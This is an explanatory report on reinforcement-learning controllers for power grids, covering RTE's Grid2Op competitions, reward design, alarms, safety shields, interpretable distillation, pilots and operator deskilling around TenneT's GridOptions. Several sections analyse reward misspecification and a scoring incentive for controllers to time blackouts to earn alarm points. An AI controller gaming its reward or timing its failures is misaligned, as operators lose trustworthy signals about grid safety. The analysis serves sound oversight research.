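Outsiders can check far more about reinforcement learning for power grids than about Google's cooling systems, because most of the grid work uses a public simulator with published rules and scores. But very little of it has been tried on a real grid. The simulator comes from RTE, the French transmission system operator (TSO), which runs the high-voltage grid and keeps it in balance. In 2019 RTE also started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which teams submit controllers that must keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks.

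### Line limits and the loss of one element

Grid operators must at all times keep every line below its thermal limit, keep voltage within a safe range, and match generation to consumption (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). A line that carries too much power overheats and sags toward the ground, so protective equipment or an operator disconnects it before it suffers permanent damage. The grid is congested when the power that producers and consumers want to exchange would overload a line.

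Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot choose which line carries it. If one line disconnects, its share moves to the others at once. Suppose three lines with the same electrical properties supply a city that uses 240 MW. Lines A and C can each carry 140 MW, and line B, which is older, can carry 110 MW. A line disconnects after 15 minutes above its limit, or immediately if its load exceeds 150% of that limit.

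| Stage | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 80 MW (57%) | 80 MW (73%) | 80 MW (57%) |
| A tree falls on line A | off | 120 MW (109%) | 120 MW (86%) |
| 15 minutes later, B trips | off | off | 240 MW (171%) |
| C trips immediately | off | off | off |

One fallen tree has blacked out the city, although every protective device worked as designed. The 2003 North American blackout spread similarly, on a far larger scale.

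To prevent this, TSOs follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to remain secure after the loss of any single element. If line A or C fails, line B has to carry half the city's demand, so these lines can safely supply at most 220 MW. At 240 MW the grid breaks the rule, even though its busiest line is only at 73% of capacity. A controller that monitors only present line loadings would not detect this violation.

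Operators have two main ways to relieve a line. The more common one is redispatch, which changes how much each power station generates. In the example, a generator inside the city could produce 20 MW more so that the lines carry 220 MW. Redispatch costs money because the TSO has to compensate producers.

The other way is to change the grid's layout, or topology. Operators can disconnect a line or split a substation, where lines, generators and consumers meet on metal bars called busbars. After line A fails, for instance, the operator could connect 105 MW of the city's demand to line B on one busbar and 135 MW to line C on the other. This keeps both lines within their limits without changing any generator's output. However, each part of the city then depends on a single line, so the operator would normally rejoin the busbars once line A is back in service.

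Switching is cheap because the breakers are already there, and many can withstand tens of thousands of operations, according to Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*. They consider it badly underused. One reason is the number of options. For a substation with two busbars and $n$ connections, of which $m$ are generators, consumers or batteries and the rest are lines, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of workable layouts as

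$$2^{\,n-1}-(2^{\,m}-1)$$

Each connection at a substation can go to either of two busbars. Layouts that differ only by swapping the busbars count as one, and layouts that cut off a generator or consumer are excluded. A substation with five connections, two of them to generators or consumers and the rest to lines, therefore has 13 possible layouts, and one with 17 connections has about 65,000. Operators mostly rely on experience to find a good layout, and conventional optimization programs struggle with so many combinations.

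### The competitions and their simulator

RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the complete state of the grid and may change the layout of one substation and switch one line. It must then wait before changing the same equipment again. The simulator calculates the new flows and disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long. If any consumer loses power, the run ends.

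The competitions became harder over time:

| Year | Substations | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching only, for one month |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance and over 65,000 possible actions |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Simulated attacks on lines, more renewable power, changes in generation |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator |
| 2022 and 2023 | 118 | 40% renewable power, under 3% fossil fuels, batteries |

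The successful controllers depend heavily on hand-written rules. Nearly all activate the learned part only when a line nears its limit, at 93% of the limit on average, and otherwise do nothing. In the three-line example, such a controller would do nothing while the grid breaks the N-1 rule. Most also use rules to reconnect lines, and many use them to return the grid to its normal layout when loadings are low. Designers usually cut the tens of thousands of possible actions to a few hundred or a few thousand, typically by simulating them and keeping the ones that work most often.

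Search can even replace learning. The teams in second and third place in 2022 used no learned component, and the runners-up reported that their experiments with reinforcement learning had produced nothing better. Good results in these competitions are therefore partly evidence that rules and fast simulation work.

### Rewards compared with what operators want

The competitions scored controllers mainly on the cost of operating the grid, but most teams trained theirs on a different measure, usually the spare capacity of the lines. Spare capacity gives feedback at every step, whereas a blackout may come only after thousands of steps.

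Van der Sar and colleagues collected the formulas. Writing $\rho_\ell$ for the loading of line $\ell$ as a fraction of its limit, one of the most common, the margin reward, is equivalent to

$$R_{\text{margin}}=\sum_{\ell}\big(1-\min(1,\rho_\ell)^2\big)$$

Another looks only at the busiest line, whose loading is $\rho_{\max}$. It equals $2-\rho_{\max}$ below 95% and $2-2\rho_{\max}$ from there on. The winners in 2022 used a third formula:

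$$R=e^{-u-0.5\,k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of disconnected lines. If no line exceeds its limit, $u$ is the amount by which $\rho_{\max}$ exceeds 0.5. Otherwise $u$ is the sum of the loadings of all overloaded lines.

Applying the three formulas to the example above gives these rewards:

| State of the grid | Margin reward | Busiest-line reward | 2022 winners' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines in service | 1.82 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
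| A off, B overloaded | 1.27 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| A off, substation split, no overload | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| A and B off, C about to trip | 2.00 | −1.43 | 0.07 |

The margin reward is higher with line B overloaded than after the split that relieves the overload, and it is highest just before the blackout. This is because a disconnected line carries nothing and so counts as having its full capacity to spare, while an overloaded line scores zero whether it is at 101% or 171%. This is reward misspecification in the strict sense, since the reward ranks the states in the wrong order. Teams that used this formula still trained working controllers, partly because a blackout ends the run and so prevents any further reward. But the controller has to learn the danger from that later loss, because the immediate reward is higher in the more dangerous states.

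None of these formulas includes cost, and operators care about at least three other things that the line loadings leave out.

**Number of switching actions.** Switching wears out equipment and takes up operators' time. The winners in 2023 added 4 points to the reward for every step in which their controller did nothing, which is more than the busiest-line reward can ever give. Acting could therefore increase the total reward only by raising later rewards or avoiding the 10-point penalty for a blackout.

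Grids tend to withstand faults better in their normal layout, where no substation is split into separate electrical parts. One team in 2020 added a reward term for distance from this layout, but most use a rule to restore it. A controller from 2025 does so only between 3 and 6 a.m., when the grid tends to be more stable.

The basic simulator tests whether the grid survives the events that occur in the simulation, but not whether it would survive one more fault. Adding simulated attacks partly tests for this. One team also built a teacher program that tried each action in combination with the loss of each of several lines and kept the actions that remained safe. Training on the teacher's choices, adding a rule for restoring the normal layout, and improving the code together raised an earlier controller's score from 46.9 to 49.1.

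### Cases in which the reward changed behavior

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, give a clear example. They trained a controller to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value on a synthetic grid with 200 nodes, partly by moving 17 tap changers, mechanical devices that adjust the voltage of transformers. The original reward depended only on the voltages. In 2,605 of 10,000 test cases the controller moved all 17 devices. The team then added a bonus for each device left alone:

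$$r = r_{\text{voltage}} + \varepsilon N$$

$N$ is the number of unchanged devices and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the bonus. As the designers raised $\varepsilon$, the controller moved fewer devices and still corrected the voltages. Before they added the bonus, the controller made unnecessary moves because its objective didn't penalize them, not because its predictions were wrong.

A controller can also meet its main goal and still leave another limit broken. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested controllers that adjusted power stations, using operating data from the East China Grid. Three of them solved every frequency problem and would have scored perfectly on frequency alone, but lines were still overloaded afterwards in 68, 86 and 16 cases respectively.

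A single score also forces designers to fix the weights before they know the trade-offs. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of the TSOs 50Hertz and TenneT, keeps three rewards separate: line loading, distance from the normal layout and switching frequency. It trains a set of controllers with different weights, and an operator could choose among them. The results show conflicts that a single score would hide. For example, less switching can leave the grid in an unusual layout for longer, because returning to normal is itself a switching action.

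In one study, when lines failed at random up to four times a day, the best multi-objective controllers kept the grid running for 90% of the available time on average, compared with 66% for a controller trained on line loading alone. This difference is suggestive at most, because the grid had five substations and the controllers were tested on only two weeks. The 90% figure also comes from picking the best of several multi-objective controllers in each training run, which favors that group.

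Some researchers avoid the reward problem by training a network to copy an expert's actions. *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* reports that a voltage controller trained this way outperformed earlier reinforcement-learning controllers and needed much less training time. Someone still has to decide which actions count as good, and the expert is often a program that minimizes the loading of the busiest line. The trained network can also make a small mistake, reach a situation that the expert never encountered, and then make larger mistakes.

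### Alarms and the operator's attention

The 2021 competition was based on the assumption that operators would stay in charge for the foreseeable future. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, wanted controllers to warn an operator before failing, so that the operator would not have to watch them constantly. The competition had about 100 participants. The final test covered 24 simulated weeks on the grid with 36 substations, where an opponent disconnected one line about once a day for two to eight hours.

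A controller could raise an alarm at any step and had to name one of three regions as the source of the trouble. To discourage constant alarms, the organizers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. A controller that had used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

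An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The organizers considered 35 minutes ideal, since a later alarm leaves too little time to study the problem and a much earlier one is too vague. For a blackout that came $d$ minutes after a valid alarm, they give the score as

$$S_{\text{alarm}} = 100\left(1-\frac{|35-d|}{25}\right)\times F$$

with $F=1$ for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. If several alarms were valid, the best one counted. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. A week without a blackout scored 100, whatever alarms the controller had raised. The total was

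$$\text{Score}=0.3\,S_{\text{alarm}}+0.7\,S_{\text{cost}}$$

The two best teams did as follows:

| | xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| Operating cost score | 59.8 | 54.7 |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The winning controller searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up based its alarms partly on rules about overloads and disconnected lines. It also used a learned model that estimated whether an alarm would be appropriate, which improved its alarm score by a few points in the team's own tests.

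### Is an alarm evidence of uncertainty?

The results give only weak evidence that an alarm means the controller has recognized the limits of its own ability, though an operator might interpret it that way.

The good timing of the alarms was partly luck. In two of the weeks that Marot and colleagues examined closely, both controllers raised their last alarm about 35 minutes before the blackout. Both had run out of alarm budget, and with more they would probably have raised another alarm later.

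Only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region, while guessing among three regions would have gotten about three right. This count assumes that the fraction in the formula is squared, because the published scores for individual blackouts fit the formula only that way.

Most alarms did not precede a blackout. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 during the test, and caused eight blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the controller then overcame, but the score does not separate those from false alarms.

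Marot and colleagues attached the same simple alarm rule to two controllers, one that never acted and one that searched for good actions by simulation. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It produced valid alarms in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive controller and in 10 for the active one. An improved rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The passive controller had the better alarm record even though it had no estimate of its own ability, because its failures were easier to predict.

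An alarm can therefore be useful without being evidence that the controller is uncertain. To show that the alarm reflects what the controller can handle, a test would have to compare it with a plain overload warning, count false alarms, and include kinds of faults that were absent from training. The test would also need real operators. The competition represented their attention only as a number, so it could not show whether 35 minutes is enough for a person to take over.

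The scoring also gave controllers an incentive to time their failures. Once a controller had raised an alarm, a blackout half an hour later could earn as many alarm points as no blackout, while a blackout outside the window lost 200 points. Marot and colleagues looked for controllers that failed on purpose at a favorable time and found none. The 70% weight on operating cost presumably discouraged this.

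### A shield that simulates each action

Unlike an alarm, which alerts a person who can help, a safety shield blocks the action itself. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op. A trained neural network proposes a change to the grid's layout, and the shield simulates the next step. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the change and the controller does nothing in that step. The shield works the same way regardless of how the network was trained.

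Malik forced a line out of service on the grid with 14 substations and let each controller run for up to 200 steps, or almost 17 hours. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary network with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

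The shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary network. Malik describes the limits as guaranteed, but the second row shows that they were not, because lines still reached 114% on average. Vetoing a harmful action does not remove an existing overload. A stressed grid has no safe fallback like full cooling in a data center, and doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. Malik acknowledges that looking only one step ahead also misses overloads that build up later.

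The two-level controller, in which the network chooses only among a few broad changes to the layout, needed one veto in every four runs. On a larger grid that none of the controllers had trained on, the full two-level system and the ordinary network without a shield both survived all 200 steps, with highest loadings of 87% and 88% respectively. The test was apparently too easy or too short to show a difference between them.

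A supervisor can also learn from the number of vetoes. A network that triggers 24 vetoes in about 13 hours is a poor match for the grid it runs on, and a person can see that before anything fails. However, the shield needs a fast and accurate model of the grid. Grid2Op supplies one that matches its simulated grid almost exactly, but no real operator has a model that accurate.

### Turning a network into readable rules

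Engineers cannot tell from a neural network's weights why it selects a particular action. Policy distillation addresses this by training a simpler program to imitate the network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network on the 14-substation grid, recorded its actions in situations where a line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree to those records. In the tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions leads to one of 100 outcomes, each of which names an action.

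The first question is whether a certain piece of equipment is connected to a certain busbar. One outcome, rearranging substation 8, covers about 90% of the recorded situations. Most of the less common outcomes rearrange substation 3. An engineer can check these rules one by one and quickly see that the controller relies on very few of its 219 possible actions.

The tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of test cases, and it performed better. Out of 100 simulated three-week periods, a controller that never acted completed 3 without a blackout, the network completed 37 and the tree completed 59. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network, which chose partly at random and had not finished learning, sometimes picked a poor action where the tree always took the most common one.

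The tree does not explain the network's decisions, though, because the network relied mainly on line loadings and the tree on which equipment was connected to which busbar. Auditing the tree is therefore useful only if it replaces the network. The tree's rules may also fail when a familiar layout occurs with unfamiliar flows. In one period that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding separate action filters and a fallback to conservative operation before any real use. Reviewers can find a dangerous action more easily when the rules are readable, but they still have to recognize that it is dangerous.

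### Failure rates and the distance from a real grid

These failure rates are extremely high for a real grid. The best controllers of 2021 blacked out the grid in a third of the test weeks, and the decision tree of 2026 did so in 41 of 100 three-week periods, even though its lines were not attacked. Results vary widely with the test. One controller from 2021 completed 96.5% of its weeks on a version of the smallest competition grid. A controller published in 2024 kept the 118-substation grid of 2022 running for about five days on average, up from four for the same team's previous version. Marchesini and colleagues, who tested widely used methods on such tasks, concluded that real grids will require new algorithms.

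These numbers do not predict how often a real grid would fail. The competitions include far more line failures than most grids experience, and they treat the loss of a single consumer as a total defeat. In other respects the simulator is easier than reality:

- It balances generation and demand and controls voltage by itself. Excessive voltage was central to the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025, so these controllers have had no practice with that kind of failure.
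- It gives the controller a complete and correct picture of the grid, with none of the drifting or broken sensors that BCOOLER had to deal with.
- It lets the controller try an action in simulation before taking it.
- Its grids are small. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, uses a model with about 21,000 nodes, which Shi and colleagues reduced to about 1,200 for their tests.

Shi and colleagues examined some of these differences for voltage control. They trained controllers on models with errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of every line, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still corrected the voltages but reduced energy losses less effectively. On the New England model, a controller also handled ten combinations of line failures that were not in its training. These results are encouraging, but voltage control is a narrower task, and the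 "real" grid in each test was still a computer model.

### Trials with real operators

The best-documented trial was in Jiangsu province, China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi et al., 2020) describes a prototype in the control center of the provincial grid company. It exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. The prototype's task was to keep voltages within limits and reduce energy losses without overloading lines. It computed an action in less than 20 milliseconds.

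The evidence that the pilot worked consists of numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid. These studies can show that the proposed actions would have helped according to a model, but not that the software carried any of them out. The pilot is therefore best understood as a test on live data, similar to the shadow mode proposed for cooling controllers, rather than as a documented case of a learned controller running a transmission grid.

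Other Chinese projects were further from live operation. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), working with the grid company in Zhejiang province, trained controllers to adjust line flows in planning studies of future scenarios. This saves engineers much repetitive simulation, and they can examine the result long before it affects anyone.

A more recent pilot is closer to daily operation, but it runs on a local distribution grid, where a mistake affects fewer people. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), State Grid Zhejiang is using reinforcement learning in Xinchang County to manage growing local generation, and its dispatch agent was in use on June 12 as solar output surged. On transmission grids, operators have been more willing to accept software that leaves switching to people, such as TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests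 layout changes for the following day.

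## Advice tools in grid control rooms and the loss of operator skill

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and a large part of Germany, was among the first transmission system operators to put AI-based advice software into a working control room. Its GridOptions tool suggests ways to reconfigure substations, and people decide whether to use them. Advice software cannot disconnect a line by mistake. The main concern is that operators who get their plans from software may gradually lose the ability to make their own, and with it the ability to recognize a bad plan.

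### How GridOptions finds a plan

The first version covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Land there is cheap and attracts many solar parks, so power flows in patterns that operators are not used to. Every evening they check whether the next day's forecast would overload any line, with all equipment in service (N-0) or after the loss of one element (N-1). GridOptions adds possible remedies to that check. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a search in five steps:

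1. Calculate the power flows for every relevant layout and every time step of the day, using simplified equations. The program first discards layouts in which a single fault would cut off part of the grid, or which open more than three busbar couplers (the switches that join two busbars).
2. Keep the layouts that stay within the limits for long stretches, so that operators rarely have to switch.
3. Combine these layouts into plans for the whole day.
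4. Group similar plans and select 20 to 30 that use different substations and have different strengths.
5. Recalculate the selected plans with the full simulator that the operators already use.

In step 3 the program looks for the cheapest path from one layout to the next over the day. In simplified notation:

$$\min_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,c_i(\tau_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

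Here $\tau_t$ is the layout at time step $t$, $c_i$ is the cost under objective $i$, and $w_i$ is that objective's weight. Two objectives concern line loading under N-0 and N-1. The other three count the times of day when anything switches, the open couplers, and the changes needed to go from one layout to the next.

GridOptions draws many sets of these weights at random and finds the best plans for each. Suppose plan A needs no switching and loads the busiest line to 108%, while plan B needs two switching actions and brings it down to 96%. Plan B is better if the 12-point drop in loading counts for more than the two switching actions. The program can show both plans and leave that choice to the operator.

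This first version contains no model trained on data, although its developers call it AI. They list machine learning only as one way to speed it up later. TenneT's operators work from a fixed shortlist of plans, which the tool tests against each new forecast. A full search every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of unfamiliar plans each day. The developers instead run the search separately on past days and update the shortlist periodically, for example once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators.

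Researchers are still working on faster searches. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact method that enumerates the options and an evolutionary method that gradually improves a population of candidate plans.

### What the operator sees and who acts

The main screen is a table of plans. For every time step, it shows the highest line loading under N-0 and N-1, the number of substations to change, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red cells mark values above the warning thresholds. The default plan keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer whenever it is feasible. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues show one day on which the default plan would have overloaded lines for several hours. Switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time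 step.

An operator can open a plan to see which faults would bring which lines close to their limits, then open a drawing of each substation showing the switches to change. GridOptions cannot operate the switches. The operator chooses a plan, possibly using information the program did not have, and arranges the switching with colleagues, for instance by telephone.

Simple plans from the tool often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They also did better than the plans operators usually considered, but the developers left a detailed comparison over many congested days for a later article.

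Operators sometimes have good reasons to refuse a plan that looks fine in a simulation. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed suggested grid layouts to operators, asked whether they would switch to them, and turned the reasons for each refusal into constraints for the software. BCOOLER's designers needed long discussions to get similar knowledge from facility managers. Turning refusals into constraints only works while there are operators who can say what is wrong with a plan.

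### The user study

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. They held the sessions in the control room, one operator at a time.

Each of the eight went through 11 small tasks with the tool and filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. Three then returned for a second session, in which they worked freely on a few larger tasks while the researchers recorded what they did. The researchers chose two of the three for doing very well in the first session and the third for doing less well.

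| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the expected way of working | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators | 3 | 99 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about AI's potential in their work.

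These results show that operators can use the screens, but not whether the tool helps them choose better plans, because the study had no comparison group and did not score the plans. The workload score of zero suggests that the tasks were too easy to reveal much about a stressful shift. One of the researchers, Viebahn, also helped build the tool.

For supervision, the test's biggest gap is that every plan in it was good. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether operators detect poor advice. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to look at the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time when the plan is familiar, but that step is where they would catch an error in the switching instructions.

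### The critique of one-way advice

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, argue that GridOptions gives only one-way assistance. The software presents plans, but the operator cannot tell it to keep one substation unchanged and search again. Viebahn works at TenneT, so the critique comes partly from inside the company.

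Koster and colleagues listened to operators think aloud in two control room sessions and found that their decisions depended heavily on the time available and on the uncertainty of the forecast. They propose a different way of working for each period:

- **A day ahead**, forecasts disagree and there is plenty of time. The operator picks two diverging forecasts and asks the software to look for a plan that works under both.
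- **Later the same day**, the operator fixes part of a plan, has the software improve the rest, and repeats this until a series of actions covers the remaining uncertainty.
- **In real time**, after an unexpected fault, the operator restricts the search to one region and a few minutes and adopts a single plan.

These are designs for an interface, and nobody has yet measured whether they lead to better decisions. They would also add work. Koster's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), describes operators who already have to compare information across many separate systems. Another screen with more options could make matters worse unless it replaces some of the existing screens.

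In a second critique, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues (2025) write that GridOptions supports decisions but does not directly address operators' learning, trust or motivation. They suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones, and alerting them when the software recommends something for the first time. The tool also gives no estimate of its own uncertainty. They still want TenneT to have people take every action, as it does now, until the tool has proved reliable.

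### AI4REALNET and its open-source release

That framework comes from AI4REALNET, a research project with about €4 million in EU funding that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic control, and its partners include TenneT and RTE. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways for people and software to work together:

- **Full human control with AI assistance.** The software gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person carries them out. GridOptions works this way.
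- **Joint decision-making.** Both can observe, decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing. The person and the software are supposed to learn from each other.
- **Full AI control.** The software performs simple, well-understood functions by itself while a person directs them. After a fault, people must be able to step in at the most detailed level of control.

The third mode requires the most skill from operators when they have had the least practice. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues list overreliance and deskilling among the risks that the design process should reduce.

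AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official progress report for the year to September 2025. Some indicators measure the software, for example how well it recovers after simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. Others measure people's workload, trust and experience with the interface. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns in realistic digital environments.

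The progress report mentions better algorithms and simulators but contains no measurements of operators' performance. The most concrete results with working grid operators come from the eight GridOptions users, whose study received AI4REALNET funding. The protocol mentions long-term effects on people, which a test of a few hours cannot measure.

In June 2026 LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's organization for open-source energy software, accepted the project's grid software under the name AINETUS. LF Energy (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents that recommend new layouts and changes in generation, together with tools that explain the recommendations and estimate their uncertainty. Unlike GridOptions, AINETUS would therefore show operators advice from learned models. One component is meant to predict when an agent will fail, a problem that the alarms in RTE's 2021 competition had left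 largely unsolved. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one of the two use cases behind the software includes alerting the operator when limited data rule out full autonomy.

AINETUS is still at LF Energy's "sandbox" stage. In *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation, project coordinator Bessa described plans to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April and publish further releases in September 2026 and March 2027. This work prepares the software for use in a control room, but a transmission system operator would still have to test it with its own staff.

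### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case for worrying about deskilling is *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of industrial plants. It is only a few pages long, and power grids are one of its opening examples. The argument has three premises:

1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly routine, and leave the rest to people.
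2. People then practice less, and skills deteriorate without use.
3. When a person has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the situation is unusual and difficult.

Automation can therefore require more skill from operators while giving them fewer chances to acquire it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while under inexperienced operators the process swung around its target. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring the process instead of controlling it may have lost this skill.

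The first premise describes cooling plants well, since a controller like BCOOLER makes hundreds of small decisions a day that people or simple rules used to make. It describes power grids less well, because the software there takes over moderately difficult cases more than routine ones. GridOptions is of little use on a quiet day, when the default layout works, and most of the learned controllers in RTE's competitions did nothing until a line approached its limit.

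That could make the problem worse, because operators probably learn more from moderately difficult cases than from quiet days. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by RTE employees, describes operators who search for solutions mostly by hand and then check them in a simulator. Learning a different part of the system can take months of such studies. A tool that supplies solutions saves operators the search, but they also lose the practice that taught them the grid.

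The second premise is true of some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. Grid operators rely almost entirely on this second type of skill. However, the study tested the pilots only once, when they already used automation, so it could not show how good they had been before.

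The third premise applies more strongly to grids than to data centers. Grids have no safe fallback like full cooling, so an operator who takes over during a disturbance may have to find an action that nobody has planned.

### Measured loss of skill

The best-known measurement of deskilling after AI assistance comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, doctors did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

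The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall is hard to attribute to inexperience.

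Part of the fall in detection may still reflect different patients or a heavier workload. The study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes during the same months. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The third row of the table supports this doubt. AI usually raises detection, yet doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier.

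Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention because they had come to expect a prompt. That would matter just as much to a patient, but a reminder or a changed routine might reverse it quickly, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable before-and-after measurement for grid or network operators. The GridOptions study tested people once, while they were using the tool. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, proposes ways to measure operators' trust and workload when they get help from machine learning in a simulated grid. The researchers tried the method with one pilot participant. Marot, Rozier and colleagues call overreliance and deskilling among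 the most damaging risks for control rooms, but this is an expert judgment about the future, not a measured effect.

The missing study would be fairly simple. A TSO could test operators on simulated faults before introducing an advice tool, retest them without the tool a year later, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had not used it. Several TSOs would have to take part, because a modest decline would be hard to detect with only eight users, as at TenneT.

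### Time to act in two blackouts

Skill matters only if there is time to use it. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, express this as the last time to decide:

$$\text{last time to decide} = \text{deadline} - \text{lead time}$$

If a line will trip in 15 minutes and a remedy takes 10 minutes to work, the operator has 5 minutes to notice the problem, understand it and choose. Two large blackouts, neither involving a learned controller, show how much this margin can vary.

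| | North America, August 14, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early trouble | Alarm software fails at 14:14; the first of three major lines trips at 15:05 | Power oscillations at 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 |
| Start of the rapid collapse | A further major line trips at 16:05:57 | First large loss of generation at 12:32:57 |
| Collapse largely complete | About 16:13 | 12:33:24 |

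#### An hour without alarms

The 2003 timings come from the *Final Report* (2004) of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room realized this for more than an hour. The company's computer staff were working on the failed servers but did not tell the operators that the alarms were out.

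Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, although all were loaded below their limits. The first was carrying less than half of its rated load, so a controller that waits for a line to approach its limit would not have acted. Other companies called to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's screens showed nothing alarming, and its operators mostly trusted them.

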